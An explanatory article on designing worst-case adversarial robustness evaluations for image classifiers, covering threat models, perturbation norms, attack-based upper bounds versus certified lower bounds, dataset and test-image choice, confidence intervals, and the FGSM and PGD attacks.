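# Designing a worst-case adversarial robustness evaluation: dataset, attack, perturbation range and reporting

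## What a worst-case robustness test measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, models that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Around 2013 researchers found that accurate neural networks would mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. A *perturbation* is the change added to the input.

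Ordinary testing measures accuracy on unaltered inputs, called clean accuracy. A worst-case test measures accuracy after an attacker replaces each input with the most damaging version the rules allow. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give three reasons to run one. First, a real attacker may exist, such as a spammer trying to get mail past a filter. Second, a model may have to work in an unpredictable environment, and if a deliberate search finds no failures, that is strong evidence that the model won't fail by accident. Third, the test exposes a gap between machines and people, since perturbations that barely affect a person's judgment can reduce an accurate classifier's performance to the level of guessing.

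### The rules of the attack

A claim that a model withstands attack is empty unless it specifies which attacks. A *threat model* specifies them by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues insist that a defense (any change to a model or its training meant to make it harder to fool) come with a threat model, because this makes the claim of robustness falsifiable. Without one, an attacker could "break" a classifier by swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, and a defender could dismiss every successful attack as out of scope. If a defender claims robustness to one kind of perturbation, a successful attack of another kind may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

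Attackers have two main kinds of goal. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the specific wrong label the attacker chose. In some settings, only one type of error matters to the attacker. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless, but has no use for a harmless program being classified as malicious.

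For images, the permitted change is nearly always small, on the assumption that a small change leaves the true label the same. A *norm* measures the size of a perturbation, and four are in common use. If an attacker changes only two pixels, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the ℓ0 norm is 2, the number of values changed; the ℓ1 norm is 0.7, the sum of the changes; the ℓ2 norm is 0.5, the Euclidean length; and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4, the largest single change. The largest size the attacker may use is called *epsilon* (ε).

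Computers usually store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, therefore allows every colour value in the image to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Some papers write the same limit as ε = 8, so two figures can be compared only once they are on the same scale.

Norm limits describe real attackers poorly, as Carlini and colleagues concede. A malware author, for example, does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still works. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms as a minimum standard because a model that fails under such a simple limit will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, though passing does not guarantee robustness to attacks outside that limit.

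The last thing to specify is what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* test, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters and its gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input does the most harm. In a *black-box* test, the attacker sees only outputs, sometimes just the top label. Researchers measure the work an attack requires in *queries*, each of which is one forward or one backward pass through the model. By convention, both kinds of test assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after an 1883 text. Cryptography relies on it, with a public algorithm and only the key kept secret. A defender may likewise keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. A fixed random vector added to every output does not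 qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) still follows this convention. It gives the attacker the architecture, parameters, defense mechanism, loss function and gradients, and withholds only the ability to tamper with training.

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual version, contains full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

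### Two measures and a curve

Write f for the model, x for an input with true label y, and x′ for the altered input. The first standard measure fixes ε and takes the worst loss within it, where the loss L is a number that grows as the output gets worse:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this average is the share of inputs that an ideal attacker can get misclassified. One minus this average is the *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack, at a stated norm and ε. A *fixed-budget attack* is built for this measure and looks for any misclassification within ε.

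The second measure fixes no ε. It takes the *minimum distance*, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify a given input, and averages it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\ f(x')\ne y} \|x'-x\|\Big]$$

This is the *mean distance*, which many papers call mean distortion. A *minimum-distance attack* looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

The *robustness curve* plots robust accuracy against ε. It starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero and never rises as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller ε is also allowed at a larger one. An input stops counting as correct once ε reaches its minimum distance, so the minimum distances of the test inputs determine the whole curve, and the area under the curve is the mean minimum distance.

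Both measures take the worst case over perturbations and then an average over inputs. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguish this average, the adversarial risk, from worst-case risk, the largest loss on any input the model could meet. Searching for the worst-case risk would require knowing what all possible inputs look like, so adversarial risk serves as a workable substitute. However, Jung and Szyller point out that a robust accuracy of 90% doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack or how small a perturbation is enough.

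They looked for such weak spots by planting mislabelled examples in the training data, chosen to lie near the boundary between two classes. They then attacked the trained model to see whether a perturbation could make it predict the original label. On a CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples (*adversarial training*, the most widely studied defense), the attack succeeded on 91.10% of the planted examples the model had learned, at ε = 8/255. An ordinary attack on ordinary inputs succeeded 36.82% of the time at the same ε. The gap shows that a model with respectable average robustness can still be very fragile at some points. It does not measure how common such points are in normal data, because the planted examples are artificial and the attack on them pushes the model back towards the right answer.

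### Why random testing cannot replace an attack

A tester can easily estimate average performance by drawing a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, running the model on them and taking the mean. This method does not work for the maximum in the first formula or the minimum in the second. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. The chance that a million random trials all pass is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 99.9%, so a tester will almost always be unable to distinguish this system from one that never fails.

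A linear classifier has simple geometry, and its worst case can be calculated exactly. Suppose a classifier with two inputs computes the score w·x + b, with w = (3, 4) and b = 0, and chooses one class when the score is above zero and the other when it is below. The input (1, 0.5) scores 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. The boundary between the classes is the line where the score is zero. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the formula for the distance from an input to this boundary.

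In ℓ2, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary points directly opposite w. Its length is the score divided by the Euclidean length of w, which is 5/√(3² + 4²) = 1. The perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves the input to (0.4, −0.3), where the score is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Any further step in the same direction flips the label. In ℓ∞, the attacker can change both values by the full ε at once, each in the direction that lowers the score, so each unit of ε lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7. The minimum distance is therefore 5/7, or about 0.714, compared with 1 in ℓ2, so a reported distance can only be interpreted if its norm is given.

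A model can withstand heavy random noise even when an adversarial example lies very close by. In the two-dimensional example, a push of length 2, twice the minimum distance, crosses the line in a third of all directions, so random testing would work well enough. For a linear classifier with 784 inputs, the size of an MNIST image, a random push of twice the minimum distance crosses the boundary in fewer than one direction in 10⁴⁸. A random direction spreads its length over all d dimensions, so only about 1/√d of it points towards the boundary. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved that noise must be about √d times the minimum distance to cause an error, or 28 times for MNIST. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only gently, and found that it predicted the behaviour of real deep networks well. An earlier calculation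 in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) put the ratio at 15 or more for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs. The 2016 theory also implies that an attacker who can search only within a random one per cent of the dimensions needs a push of only about ten times the minimum distance.

### Why deep networks allow no such formula

Many deep networks alternate linear steps with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged (on) and turn negative ones into zero (off). As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network is linear and the distance formula holds. But a perturbation can switch units, and each pattern of on and off units gives a different linear function with its own boundary. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied aircraft collision avoidance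 networks with only 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns. They showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method needs exponentially growing time on the hardest cases.

Attacks only approximate the worst case. DeepFool, for instance, treats the network as linear around the current point, computes the smallest perturbation that would change the label under that approximation, moves there, and repeats until the network's label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this procedure is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Other attacks follow the gradient of the loss step by step and can also get stuck at a point that no small step improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere.

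### Attacks give a ceiling, proofs give a floor

A successful attack settles the matter for that input: anyone can run the altered image through the model and see the wrong label. A failed attack leaves two explanations open. Either no adversarial example exists within ε, or the attack missed it. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and so is a minimum distance found by an attack. A mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within ε works from the other side. The share of inputs with such a proof, the *certified accuracy*, is a lower bound. The truth lies somewhere between. (Papers that report error or loss in place of accuracy have the signs reversed, with the attack supplying the lower bound.)

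Clean accuracy on a test set is as likely to be too high as too low, and more test inputs shrink the error. As Uesato and colleagues stress, the error in an attack-based figure always makes the model look more robust than it is, and testing a hundred times as many images with the same weak attack does not reduce that error. It can be very large. They re-tested one ImageNet defense, which cleaned up images before classifying them, at ε = 2/255. It scored 75% against the kind of attack used in its original evaluation and 0% against a stronger one. Such a drop is typical of *gradient masking*, where a defense makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

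On small networks researchers can sometimes compute the truth itself and see how far off each bound was. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did this for four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to withstand a different ε under ℓ∞. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside the limit. Turned from error rates into robust accuracy, the results of Tjeng and colleagues are these:

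| ε | Ceiling from the PGD attack | Exact robust accuracy | Floor from an earlier proof method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

The attack's estimate of robust accuracy was nearly exact at ε = 0.1 but almost ten points too high at ε = 0.4, even though the dataset was simple and nothing in the network was designed to thwart the attack. The older proof method had a larger error, but it erred on the safe side by underestimating robust accuracy.

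Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made the same comparison for minimum distance in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They ran one of the strongest attacks of the time on a tiny MNIST network with 72 hidden units, then searched for the provably smallest perturbation to each target label. Under ℓ∞ the attack came within about 12% of the optimum on average, over the cases where the search finished. This is reassuring about strong attacks in general but less so about single images, because in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's result. In the worst of these, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Restarting from random points did not help much.

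### What a certificate can and cannot prove

Certification means producing such proofs. The simplest method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. In the linear example with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, the first input can range from 0.5 to 1.5 and the second from 0 to 1. The score is therefore at least 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0 = 1.5, which is above zero, so no permitted perturbation changes the label. In a deep network, the ranges widen at every layer because the method ignores how the values depend on each other, so the final range may include zero even when no adversarial example exists.

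Verifiers that rely on such over-estimates are *incomplete*, meaning they certify some robust inputs and leave the rest undecided. A *complete* verifier returns either a proof or an adversarial example for every input if given enough time, but that can be a long time. Tjeng and colleagues ran a complete verifier on a CIFAR-10 network with over 100,000 ReLUs, far more than earlier complete verifiers had handled. It succeeded because most of the ReLUs provably never switch between active and inactive within a small ε. But that network, trained to be easy to verify at 8/255, misclassified 72.93% of clean images.

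The trade-off has eased since then but still exists. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defenses with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the best model has 75.28% robust accuracy and the average over 98 models is 53.44%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the average over 30 models is 46.69%. These figures are upper bounds on the models' worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower them. The best certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) is 40.39%. The figures come from different models, so the gap between 75% and 40% reflects both real differences in robustness and robustness that certification could not prove.

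Two networks from Melis and colleagues show more clearly how accuracy under attack differs from certified accuracy. They have the same architecture, and both were tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with AutoAttack and a verifier. The first, trained only to resist attacks, kept 41.99% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and its certified accuracy was recorded as roughly zero. The second, trained with certification in view, kept 36.69% under attack and had 35.84% certified, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The first network's true robust accuracy has an upper bound but practically no lower bound. It may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can show it. Making the second network certifiable also lowered its clean accuracy, which was 53.69% against 73.55% for the first.

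A certificate also covers less than the word suggests. It applies only to particular inputs, usually the images of a test set, and Carlini and colleagues point out that it proves nothing about other images, which are the ones a user of the model cares about. It holds only for the stated norm and ε, so it may not cover a rotation of the image. Some certificates hold only with high probability, including those from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Within its scope, though, a certificate is a much stronger claim than an attack result. One counterexample inside the certified region refutes it, as Jung and Szyller observe, whereas a robust accuracy of 60% already means that four inputs in ten will fail.

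### The field's main guidance

For most large models, the evidence is an upper bound on robustness from an attack, and its value depends on how hard someone tried to lower it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* is the field's main guide to making that effort. Its forerunner was Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), a web page based on a conference talk. Carlini has since marked the page as superseded by the longer paper. The talk followed a study in which Carlini and two co-workers re-examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that over half were much weaker than claimed.

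The 2019 paper is written for people who build defenses and for the readers and reviewers who judge them. It starts with principles, chiefly that an evaluation needs a precise threat model and that the defense's own designers should sincerely try to break it. It then gives a checklist of common errors, with the reasoning behind each item. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations in which that check would have exposed the flaw.

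They also warn against using the list as a test to pass. Its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, because a useless defense could probably satisfy all of them and some of the strongest defenses known at the time did not. The list records the errors common in February 2019, and they expected later ones to be different. They think someone else should still re-evaluate a defense that has been through every check. By their count, only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed a new one.

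## Choosing the dataset and the test inputs

After stating a threat model, an evaluator must choose which images to attack. A defense may work on one dataset only because of a quirk that other datasets lack. To claim that a defense works on images in general, its designers should therefore test it on the most complex dataset they have in mind, where such quirks are least likely to help. If the defense will only protect a handwritten-digit classifier, MNIST is a fair test.

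### What each dataset makes easy

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual input size | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, colour | 224 × 224, colour |
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Images in the usual test set | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Under an ℓ∞ limit, higher-resolution images allow a larger total change because they contain more values that can be perturbed. At ε = 8/255, the largest permitted perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.7, on CIFAR-10 and (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2, on ImageNet. Attacks on complex data also tend to need more iterations.

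The separation between classes matters too. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, ran the same targeted attack on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The mean ℓ2 distance between original and adversarial images was 2.05 on MNIST but only 0.169 on CIFAR-10, although a CIFAR-10 image contains about four times as many pixel values. The networks had different designs, so the datasets may not explain the whole gap, but even an undefended MNIST network clearly has a wide margin.

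Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are close in meaning, as *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out. This makes untargeted attacks easier, because changing the predicted label from one dog breed to another counts as a success. Evaluators who care about serious errors should record which wrong labels the model gives, or also run targeted attacks.

CIFAR-10 lies between the two. It has colour and texture, but its images are small enough for most research groups to attack the whole test set. A defense that works on CIFAR-10 may still fail on larger images. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of JumpReLU, which works well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

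### How MNIST misled researchers

The main evidence against relying on MNIST dates from 2017 and 2018, when some researchers tested their defenses only on MNIST. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on adversarial examples from a PGD attack. Under the strongest attack they tried, their MNIST network had 89.3% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, while their CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% at 8/255, about a tenth of that limit.

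The first layer of the MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel value x, where α and β are constants, so it outputs zero for every pixel below a threshold. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the filter outputs zero both before and after an attacker raises a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, so the perturbation never reaches the second layer.

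This trick works because MNIST images are almost black and white. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that, in an average image, over 80% of pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, an attacker limited to 0.3 can flip only pixels in that middle range. When Tramèr and colleagues added rounding to a network with no adversarial training, an iterative white-box attack at ε = 0.3 caused an error rate of at most 11.4%, which is about as good as the result of Madry and colleagues. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a simple thresholding layer gave nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1.

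Thresholding probably does not explain all of the trained network's robustness. Madry and colleagues tried to build the same features into a network by hand, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues ran a wider set of attacks at ε = 0.3. These reduced a rounding network to 64% accuracy, while the network from Madry and colleagues kept 88%. Rounding also blocks the gradients that many attacks need, so the earlier result may overstate how robust rounding makes a network. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that learned thresholds and gradient masking often occur together on MNIST, but that the number of thresholding filters does not reliably predict masking.

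The rounding defense does not carry over to photographs, which are full of intermediate pixel values. *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) notes that later studies found simple rounding ineffective on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST the protection is narrow. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit by 20 degrees before attacking, accuracy fell to 65% for both the rounding network and the adversarially trained one, although rotation alone caused an error rate under 5%. Rounding can also erase changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows digits that were altered enough for people to read them differently, but that rounding makes identical to the originals.

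A detector is meant to recognise adversarial examples and reject them, rather than label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers, starting with an attacker who did not know that a detector was present. This is the weakest test a detector can face, yet several methods that passed it on MNIST failed it on CIFAR-10.

One of these methods used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Adversarial MNIST images put unusual weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit. Border pixels in a normal image are nearly always exactly zero, while the attack left them slightly above zero. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the method detected no difference between normal and adversarial ones.

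Another method, kernel density estimation, flagged an image if the network's internal representation of it was unlike those of training images in the predicted class. It caught adversarial examples on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical of their predicted class than the original images were of theirs. A third method trained the network to put adversarial examples in a separate class. It detected 98.5% of them on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 detecting 70% meant also rejecting 40% of normal images. Its designers had made no claim about CIFAR-10, so this result shows a limit of the method but doesn't refute their claims.

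One detector randomly switched off parts of the network and flagged images whose predictions varied from run to run. It caught more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 (95%) than on MNIST (75%), so a dataset that is harder for the classifier is not always harder for the defense. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors with attacks designed against each one, and on CIFAR-10 the altered images still looked unchanged to a person.

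### What researchers use now

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner called CIFAR-10 a reasonable test and expected that ImageNet might become necessary as defenses improved. That has largely happened. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's *SoK* (2024) gathered 83 papers on image attacks published from 2022 onwards and compared a selection of them, in which ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were the most studied datasets.

ImageNet was the hardest dataset for the RobustBench models that Bunzel surveyed in 2026. The ImageNet models had lower average robust accuracy than the CIFAR-10 models, even though their ℓ∞ perturbation limit was half as large. CIFAR-10 is still more common, with about three times as many models. Testing a new defense only on MNIST would therefore fall well short of current practice. Results on CIFAR-10 alone can be compared with those of many other defenses, but they are weaker evidence of robustness on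 full-size photographs.

### What small datasets are still good for

Small images make exact verification feasible, as with the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified. An evaluator can calibrate an attack on such a network before running it on a model too large to verify.

A failure on an easy dataset is also informative, and finding one takes little compute. Schott and colleagues argued in 2018 that even MNIST was unsolved. The adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues did well under ℓ∞, the norm used in its training, but its median minimum distance under ℓ2 was only 1.4, against 1.1 for an undefended network. Under ℓ0 it did worse than the undefended network, with a median minimum of 4 changed pixels, against 9 for the undefended one. These results are enough to reject a claim of general robustness without an ImageNet experiment.

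Success on MNIST is much weaker evidence. Schott and colleagues proposed a defense that learns a separate model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. It had 99% clean accuracy on MNIST and a median adversarial distance of 2.3 under ℓ2, the largest of any model they tested. In a preliminary trial on CIFAR-10, it reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered images, so it was not yet a useful classifier there, regardless of its robustness.

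### Choosing the images

The full test set is the best choice when the evaluator has enough compute. An attack with 100 steps, each taking one forward and one backward pass, needs 10 million passes for all 50,000 ImageNet test images and 200,000 for a subset of 1,000. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) found that most ImageNet studies use a subset for this reason. Evaluators should draw the subset at random before running any attack, because some images are far harder to attack than others.

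Pestana and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by collecting images that are hard to attack. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, using keywords for the ImageNet classes, and kept the 434,337 that three standard networks all classified correctly. They then attacked each of these images with PGD at ε = 0.01 and kept the 15,554 that all three networks still classified correctly.

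The selected images were compared with ordinary ones by running the same attack on random subsets of 5,000 images from each source. VGG-16, an undefended network that was not used in the selection, kept about 54% accuracy on the selected images and under 1% on random ImageNet images. Two of the networks used in the selection scored about 100% on the selected images, but the selection guaranteed this.

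The choice of images can therefore make an undefended network look like a moderately successful defense. It also inflates the results of real defenses. Pestana and colleagues tested ResUpNet, a defense that tries to remove the perturbation before classification, with VGG-16 and the same attack. Accuracy was 12.0% on non-robust images and 69.2% on the selected ones. They say that some papers have hand-picked clean images to report defense accuracy near 100%.

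Selection can happen without intent to deceive. Keeping only images that several networks classify correctly removes the difficult ones and changes the mix of classes. The collection of 15,554 images contained no images from 396 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An image's texture also seems to affect its robustness. A simple classifier given only texture statistics could tell robust images from non-robust ones 75% of the time, and images with strong contrasts between neighbouring pixels were more likely to be non-robust.

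Ozbulak and colleagues found a similar split within ImageNet. They applied only random noise and contrast changes to the 19,025 test images that seven networks all classified correctly. About half the images then got a different label from at least one network. Adversarial examples made from these images fooled other networks far more often than those made from the rest.

### Correctly classified images or all images

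Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an input must start out correctly classified. One argument for excluding misclassified images is that an attack on them succeeds by default, so they provide no information about the attack. Excluding them makes sense for comparing attacks on a single model, but in an evaluation of a defense it hides any drop in clean accuracy that the defense causes.

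An evaluator should count all test images, treat those the model already misclassifies without an attack as failures, and report clean accuracy on the same set. Testing each model only on the images it first classified correctly gives the models different test sets and can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A classifies 90% of clean images correctly and 54% under attack, while model B scores 70% and 49%. Model A is right more often in both conditions, but if each model is tested only on the images it first got right, A scores 54/90, or 60%, and B scores 49/70, or 70%.

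The same problem affects attack success rates. In one comparison by Fenaux and Kerschbaum, an attack succeeded 69.58% of the time on a defended ImageNet network. That network already misclassified 37.44% of clean images, so the attack accounted for only about 32 points. They propose a corrected score, the square of the success rate minus the square of the clean error rate. Reporting clean and robust accuracy side by side gives the same information and is easier to interpret.

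When measuring minimum adversarial distances, Schott and colleagues assign a distance of zero to misclassified clean images and an infinite distance to failed attacks. They report the median, which stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the images, whereas a single failure would make the mean infinite.

### How many images are enough

If a model is correct on a share p of n randomly chosen images under attack, the standard error of that share is

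$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side. For a robust accuracy of 60%, the intervals are:

| Images attacked | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.6 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 point |
| 50,000 | ± 0.4 points |

Halving the interval takes four times as many images. A thousand images are enough to show that a defense reported at 60% really has 20%, but not to rank two defenses that score 60% and 62%. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails on all 1,000 images, the formula gives an error of zero, but the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

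The interval accounts only for random variation in which images are drawn, not for a biased selection of images or a weak attack. Ozbulak and colleagues found that random draws of 1,000 images could differ by up to 12.5% in how often adversarial examples made on one network fooled another. That is an extreme case, since the formula implies that two such draws will differ by less than about 4.4 points 95% of the time. But a researcher who tried many draws and reported only the most favourable one could raise the measured robustness by several points without changing the defense.

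### Comparing two defenses on the same images

Suppose defense A scores 63% and defense B scores 60%, each on its own random set of 1,000 images. The 95% interval for the difference is 3 ± 4.3 percentage points, so B may be the better defense. Part of this uncertainty comes from the images, since A's set may be easier than B's.

Testing both on the same 1,000 images removes that source of error. Images that both defenses survive, or both fail, add nothing to the difference between them. Say both survive on 580 images, both fail on 350, only A survives on 50 and only B on 20. The scores are still 63% and 60%, but the standard error of the difference is now

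$$\frac{\sqrt{(50+20)-(50-20)^2/1000}}{1000}\approx 0.0083$$

The interval shrinks to 3 ± 1.6 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. This narrowing depends on the two defenses failing on mostly the same images, which is common when some images are much easier to attack than others.

The comparison also requires the same threat model and an equally serious attack on each defense. Carlini and colleagues recommend recording whether any attack succeeded on each image, and comparing defenses on that basis. If researchers publish these records with the list of images, others can compare a new defense with an old one without repeating the old attacks.

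## Choosing strong general-purpose attacks

After choosing the images, the evaluator needs to choose an attack. Stronger attacks give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. General-purpose attacks are the natural starting point because they work on most classifiers with little or no tuning.

### From one step to many

The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

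$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each input value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The function sgn keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. No attack within the same ℓ∞ limit does better against a linear classifier. In the earlier two-input example, FGSM reaches the boundary at the minimum distance of 5/7.

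In a deep network, the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the network's output a distance ε away. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 1 point, and raising one input value by 0.2 turns that lead into a deficit of 0.2, but raising it by 0.3 restores a lead of 0.5. With ε = 0.3, FGSM takes a single step to 0.3 and fails, while an attack with steps of 0.1 would find the adversarial example at 0.2.

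Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes such smaller steps. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back inside the limit. The attack works as follows:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within ε of it.
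2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project. With ε = 0.03, a pixel that began at 0.50 must stay between 0.47 and 0.53, so the projection cuts a move to 0.54 back to 0.53. It also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the iterations run out.

Under ℓ2, PGD usually scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε. The evaluator can restart the attack from several random points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

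FGSM should never be the only test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that one CIFAR-10 defense, tested at ε = 8/255, kept 60.44% accuracy under FGSM, 52.70% under 20-step PGD, 51.07% under 100-step PGD and 48.10% under AutoAttack. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the defense's robust accuracy by at least 12 points.

The error can be far larger when a network's training also used a single-step attack. Such training takes little compute, but it sometimes ends in *catastrophic overfitting*, where the network resists the single-step attack but loses nearly all its resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that one fast training method avoided this collapse only about half the time, and that testing with FGSM alone could not distinguish the runs that collapsed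 from those that didn't.

### Two ways PGD fails

PGD became the standard attack, but it can miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss function.

PGD with a fixed step size can oscillate around a maximum of the loss without reaching it. Suppose the loss is highest when one input value has moved by 0.25, and the step size is 0.1. PGD moves to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3 indefinitely. A very small step would avoid this, but it makes slow progress and explores little of the permitted region. When Croce and Hein ran 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε, the loss soon levelled off for all but the smallest step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. The best step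 size also varied between models. A large iteration count therefore doesn't show that an attack was strong.

The second failure comes from the loss. A classifier gives each class i a raw score zᵢ, called a *logit*, and picks the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the *cross-entropy* loss is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability:

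$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \mathrm{CE}=-\log p_y$$

Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the weights are nearly 0.

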